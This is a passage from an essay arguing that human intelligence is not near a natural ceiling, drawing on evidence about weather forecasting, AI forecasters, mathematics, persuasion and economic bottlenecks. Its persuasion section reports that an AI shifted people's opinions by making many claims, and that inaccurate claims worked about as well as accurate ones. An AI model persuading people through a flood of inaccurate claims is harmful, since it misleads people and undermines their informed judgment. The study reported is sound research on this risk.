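Selection hasn't stopped, however, because people with some genes still have more children than people with others. In 2017 Augustine Kong and his colleagues reported that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants linked to longer schooling had slightly fewer children, so those variants had been getting rarer over the 20th century. This trend gives no reason to expect evolution to make us cleverer, but it contradicts the claim that selection has nothing to act on. In another culture, selection could favor those variants.

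Even if Miles were right about selection, his limit would apply only to intelligence that evolves. He writes that we are the smartest beings the universe can get to "naturally," and chip designers don't depend on natural selection.

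## What limits performance outside games, and what machines have reached

Faster chips don't help when a task requires information that nobody has. If someone shuffles a deck thoroughly and asks for the top card, a child and a superintelligence each have a 1 in 52 chance of naming it. Many tasks outside games also depend partly on unavailable information, so their task maximum is below a perfect score.

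### Chaos and the weather

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two reasons a machine might have little room to beat us at a task. The task can be so easy, like tic-tac-toe, that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. The paper's main example of a hard task is predicting a *chaotic* system, in which small errors grow exponentially.

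Suppose that a forecast starts with an error ε, that the error doubles every d days, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches E. The forecast then lasts for

T = d × log₂(E/ε)

If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Quantum uncertainty rules out a measurement error of zero, so the prediction horizon T is always finite. Heninger and Johnson conclude that most predictions about the distant future of a chaotic system are impossible, however intelligent the predictor.

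Intelligence can still help where long-range prediction fails. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but anyone with the records can estimate how often it rains there in June. People can also act without long forecasts. A sailor who can't predict next week's wind can still reach port by adjusting the sails whenever it changes.

Weather is the standard example of chaos. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which suggested that forecasts have a limit of about two weeks. In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason why better measurements might never get past such a limit. Errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storms. If correcting the errors at each finer scale extends the forecast by only half as much as at the scale before,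 the total extension is limited, as in Walsh's series of shrinking gains.

Later estimates are slightly longer. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite a 2019 estimate that errors in the starting conditions ten times smaller than today's would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other simulations gave 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

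People without computers were far from any of these limits. In 1861 Robert FitzRoy began publishing daily weather forecasts in *The Times*, based on telegraphed observations. They looked two days ahead and were often wrong. Forecasts from physical models, which calculate how the air will move, are now useful up to about ten days ahead. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, an AI model trained on past weather, beat the leading physical model on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures over forecasts of up to ten days. The European forecasting centre has run its own AI model alongside its physical one since February 2025.

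*Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) explains that a good AI weather model has to reproduce the chaos in the atmosphere, so small errors in its starting data still grow.

Vonich and Hakim's experiment suggests that the limit of weather prediction may be further away than meteorologists thought. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran GraphCast from the recorded weather, compared the forecast with what happened, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the adjusted forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and were still detectably better than unadjusted ones at 33 days.

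But Vonich and Hakim knew how the weather had turned out when they adjusted the starting conditions, and nobody knows how to find such conditions in advance. Some of the adjustments also only compensated for flaws in GraphCast. The same starting conditions cut the error at four days by 62 per cent in GraphCast but by only 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather, another AI model. So the experiment is good evidence against treating two weeks as a proven ceiling, but weaker evidence that the real ceiling is a month.

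Whichever figure is right, weather forecasting has a low ceiling, and unaided people were still far below it. Defenders of the ceiling argument therefore need to show that people are already close to the ceiling on a task, as well as that the task is partly unpredictable.

### The best possible forecast

Nobody has an equation for how accurately anyone can forecast events such as elections and wars, but we can calculate the limit for any event whose probability we know. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, defines it as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

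Suppose that the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q. The event happens with probability p, and the forecaster then scores (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p, so the best expected score is p(1 − p). If the true chance is 0.2, nobody can average below 0.16, and a forecaster who says 0.3 averages 0.17.

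Those two scores look almost the same, but an insurer who believed the worse forecast would charge 50% more than the risk justified. Small differences close to the floor can matter a lot to people who use the forecasts.

The floor also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose strikes happen at 20 per cent of factories, and only at those where the union has called a meeting, which half have. A forecaster who doesn't know which unions have called meetings can do no better than say 20 per cent for every factory, for an average score of 0.16. One who checks can say 40 per cent for the factories with meetings and zero for the others, which lowers the best average score to (0.24 + 0)/2, or 0.12.

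Machines can read much more than human forecasters can in the same time. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Amharic election results from the Ethiopian election board's files to answer a single question. A human forecaster could have found the same documents but would rarely have had the time. The author estimates that an AI model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

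### Machines against the best forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. So far, the best AI systems have caught up with the best people without clearly passing them.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

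AI systems likely matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. The institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024, so it had to estimate how the same people would have done on the newer questions.

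Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, objects in *Not So Fast* that this was a poor comparison. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising. The firm sells human forecasts, but the complaint is fair. Good Judgment also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so a high score on those questions might come mostly from copying those prices.

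Using ForecastBench's public results, Dominus (2026), in the pseudonymous forum post *The Copier Line*, found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters beat the market price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A tie between people and machines is weak evidence of equal skill if both are close to a price that either could have copied.

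Two competitions run by the forecasting site Metaculus provide more recent human forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours developing the winning AI. But the humans who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

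Metaculus also pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team made up of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
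| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better. But when Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places.

These two seasons of results near zero fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people were already near the limit, in which case the bots should now stop improving. They also fit the view that the bots are just passing the human level and will keep improving.

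Disagreements between forecasters are more informative. If two forecasters have the same information and are both at the floor, they must give the same number for every question, because each gives the true chance. Good Judgment reports that before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, its superforecasters put the chance of an interest rate cut at 100 per cent, the markets put it in the low 90s, and an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* was below 90 for a time. These forecasts can't all have been right. The Fed did cut rates, but a cut would also have been likely if the true chance had been 90 per cent, so this one outcome doesn't show which forecast was right.

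Ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. So at most a small, carefully selected group of people could be near the maximum in forecasting.

### Research mathematics

Mathematics has no known task maximum. A single problem has a correct answer, but mathematicians can always pose another, and nobody has found a limit to how hard the problems get. Chance doesn't limit performance either, because a proof is valid or it isn't.

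Open problems test a machine against everyone who has tried to solve them, but there is no known solution to compare with the machine's. A company's announcement that its model has proved something is only a claim until someone checks the proof. Mathematicians can read the proof, which may take months, or translate it into a language such as Lean, in which a computer verifies every step. A person still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

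OpenAI's most famous claim, that its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, is unsettled for now. The management scholar Gautam Mukunda cites the claim in his Korea Times column *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. The problem is whether the standard equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for solving it and waits at least two years after publication before paying.

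An AI model has also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, according to the economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion. The conjecture, which is 87 years old, is that a certain kind of formula can always be reversed by another of the same kind. If the disproof is an explicit counterexample, checking it takes only algebra, even if finding it was extremely hard. Smith adds that AI solved an important open question in quantum cryptography at about the same time, and that Erdős problems, the many questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, are now almost easy for the best models.

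Each confirmed solution is a result people had not reached, though it may have been within their reach. Some problems are open mainly because few people have tried them. That isn't true of the Jacobian conjecture, which is notorious for its many published proofs that turned out to be wrong. We also hear more about the problems models solve than about the ones they fail on, so a list of successes doesn't give their success rate.

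Smith mentions that Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution. This supports Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever a machine discovers, but it doesn't support the last step of the ceiling argument, because people had not found the solution in 87 years.

### Full marks

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems get nearly everything right. Scores then level off because the test has few problems left for those systems to solve, and someone could mistake this plateau for a ceiling on intelligence.

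The Elo formula gives a rough idea of how large a difference in ability a test can fail to show. If each problem is treated as an opponent with a rating, and solving it counts as a win, then a solver rated 800 points above the problems solves 99 per cent of them, and one rated 1,600 points above solves 99.99 per cent. On a test of 50 equally hard problems, the weaker solver gets full marks about 61 per cent of the time and the stronger one more than 99 per cent, so they have a good chance of tying despite being 800 points apart.

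Faulty test questions can also make performance appear to have reached a limit when it hasn't. If the answer sheet is wrong for one question in ten, a perfect solver scores only 90 per cent.

In forecasting, we can't tell whether a test is saturated. Superforecasters average 0.081, which is also what a perfect forecaster would average if every event had about a 9 per cent chance of happening. But someone could get the same score by making sizeable mistakes about events that were nearly certain. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore right to say that matching superforecasters doesn't mean that ForecastBench is saturated, since the best possible score may be much better than theirs.

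### Persuasion

Persuasion has no known maximum and no set of correct answers to score against. The best evidence on it comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. The study ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political, which showed how much ratings changed without persuasion. To help the humans do their best, the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of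 paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance. No individual human beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

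The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, and groups that made more claims persuaded more. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI would keep this advantage in a real campaign, where nobody will slow it down. A defender of the ceiling argument could say that people are already as good as anything could be at choosing what to write in 54 words. The experiment doesn't rule that out, but it compares people only with the AI models of 2026, which may not be the best possible either.

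In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by humans had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on giving was undetectable after about four and a half months. The conversations were also all in writing, between strangers, with participants who had agreed to take part. A canvasser might be more persuasive on a doorstep than in writing.

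Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was about persuading people to act against their own interest, and giving a few pence to a children's charity hardly tests that. But the results show that skilled people are well below the maximum for ordinary persuasion by text. They also weaken Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that chaos in the brain might protect people from manipulation, because the AI didn't need to predict what any one person would say next to shift people's average response.

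### What people still do better

Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, AI systems had done much worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they partly misunderstood the questions. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people also do better on questions about events years away, according to the Hindustan Times. That is hard to test because capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough.

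People can also gather information that isn't online by visiting a factory or phoning an official. This advantage comes more from access than from thinking, and it shrinks if a person can make phone calls for the machine.

Telling the Future notes that AI forecasting systems can't open certain web pages that people read without trouble, are sometimes overconfident, and miss connections. Because some of these faults are easy to fix, it infers that AI is not close to its own ceiling. That seems right. Where people still outperform machines, their results also prove that better performance is possible, so machines must have room to improve there.

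### When better thinking isn't worth much

Smith mainly asks why the world has changed so little when, he thinks, machines are now smarter than people. He says employment looks much the same and productivity growth is decent but not amazing. He considers whether intelligence itself has diminishing returns, and cites Chollet's claim that people are already near the maximum possible intelligence.

Smith had suggested something similar. He writes that talking to Tao about mathematics feels like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody can be much better at recommending lunch. If so, the cause is probably missing information, since a stranger can't know that you had noodles yesterday and are tired of them. A machine with a record of your last thousand meals might do much better without being any smarter,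 just as the forecaster who checked for union meetings did.

The writer Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, thinks that intelligence fills the gaps between the facts we have. It does this very well in coding and mathematics, where the gaps are regular and answers are easy to check. He argues that most of what matters depends on complex systems, where a better reasoner still needs new facts from the world.

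Mukunda makes the same argument from the time experiments take. AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and clear, as in coding and weather forecasting. A cancer treatment can take years to show whether it works, and greater intelligence can't make a patient's body respond sooner. He expects people to use AI first on problems with fast feedback, so the remaining problems will be ones where AI is less valuable.

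Computer engineers have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and a machine does it s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking takes up a fifth of a project's time, infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 1.25 times as fast, but if it takes up nine-tenths, the project would be ten times as fast.

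But the formula applies only if the thinker does the same experiments as before. Suppose a company spends one year designing each drug and nine years testing it, and that one drug in ten works. If it tries them one at a time, it needs a hundred years on average to find one that works. Instant design would save only ten of those years. If better judgment raised the success rate to one in two, the company would need twenty years, even with design and testing as slow as before. Mukunda accepts that intelligence might improve the success rate. Nobody knows by how much, because that depends on how well existing data can predict which drugs will work.

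Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He points out that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4 per cent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while factories for uranium and plutonium took 80 per cent. But cost doesn't measure contribution, and scientists also had to work out how to make the uranium and plutonium. He also cites a finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This shows that the problems got harder for people of roughly constant intelligence, but not how a much more intelligent researcher would do.

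Smith also cites Ruxandra Teslo, who attributes the slow economic effects to governance and other bottlenecks rather than to any limit on intelligence. This suggests the best reply to the whole argument, which is that delays caused by something other than intelligence aren't evidence that intelligence is near a limit. If a court has a two-year backlog, the best lawyer in the country waits as long as the worst, but that doesn't show that they are nearly equal in skill or that no better lawyer is possible.

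Intelligence could be near its maximum without more of it being worth little, and the reverse is also possible. Even if much greater intelligence is possible, a brilliant lawyer might be of little use until the hearing. Smith argues that machines could raise productivity enormously even if they never think much better than people, because a company can build more of them whenever it likes.

The argument from delays is still a serious one when predicting what AI will do to the economy by a certain date. It is a good reason to doubt that cancer will disappear in five years. Economies have been slow to use even much simpler inventions. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their buildings around the motors.

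### A limit by agreement

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, evidently doesn't expect machine intelligence to reach a natural limit soon. On 30 November 2026 he called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", according to NDTV Profit (2026). He would raise the limits as safety measures and human abilities improve. In a blog post published with his statement, OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The company also asks developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

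The proposal makes sense only if machines can far surpass people. It isn't evidence that they can, since Altman runs a company that sells AI and could be wrong about how capable it will become.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Like the Brier score, perplexity has a floor, because even a perfect predictor can't always know which word a writer will choose. It also doesn't measure intelligence relative to people very well. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that a small version of GPT-3 already predicted the next piece of text better than people did, though it was far below them at most other things. The other tests OpenAI would use alongside perplexity would therefore have to show how far above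 people a system is.
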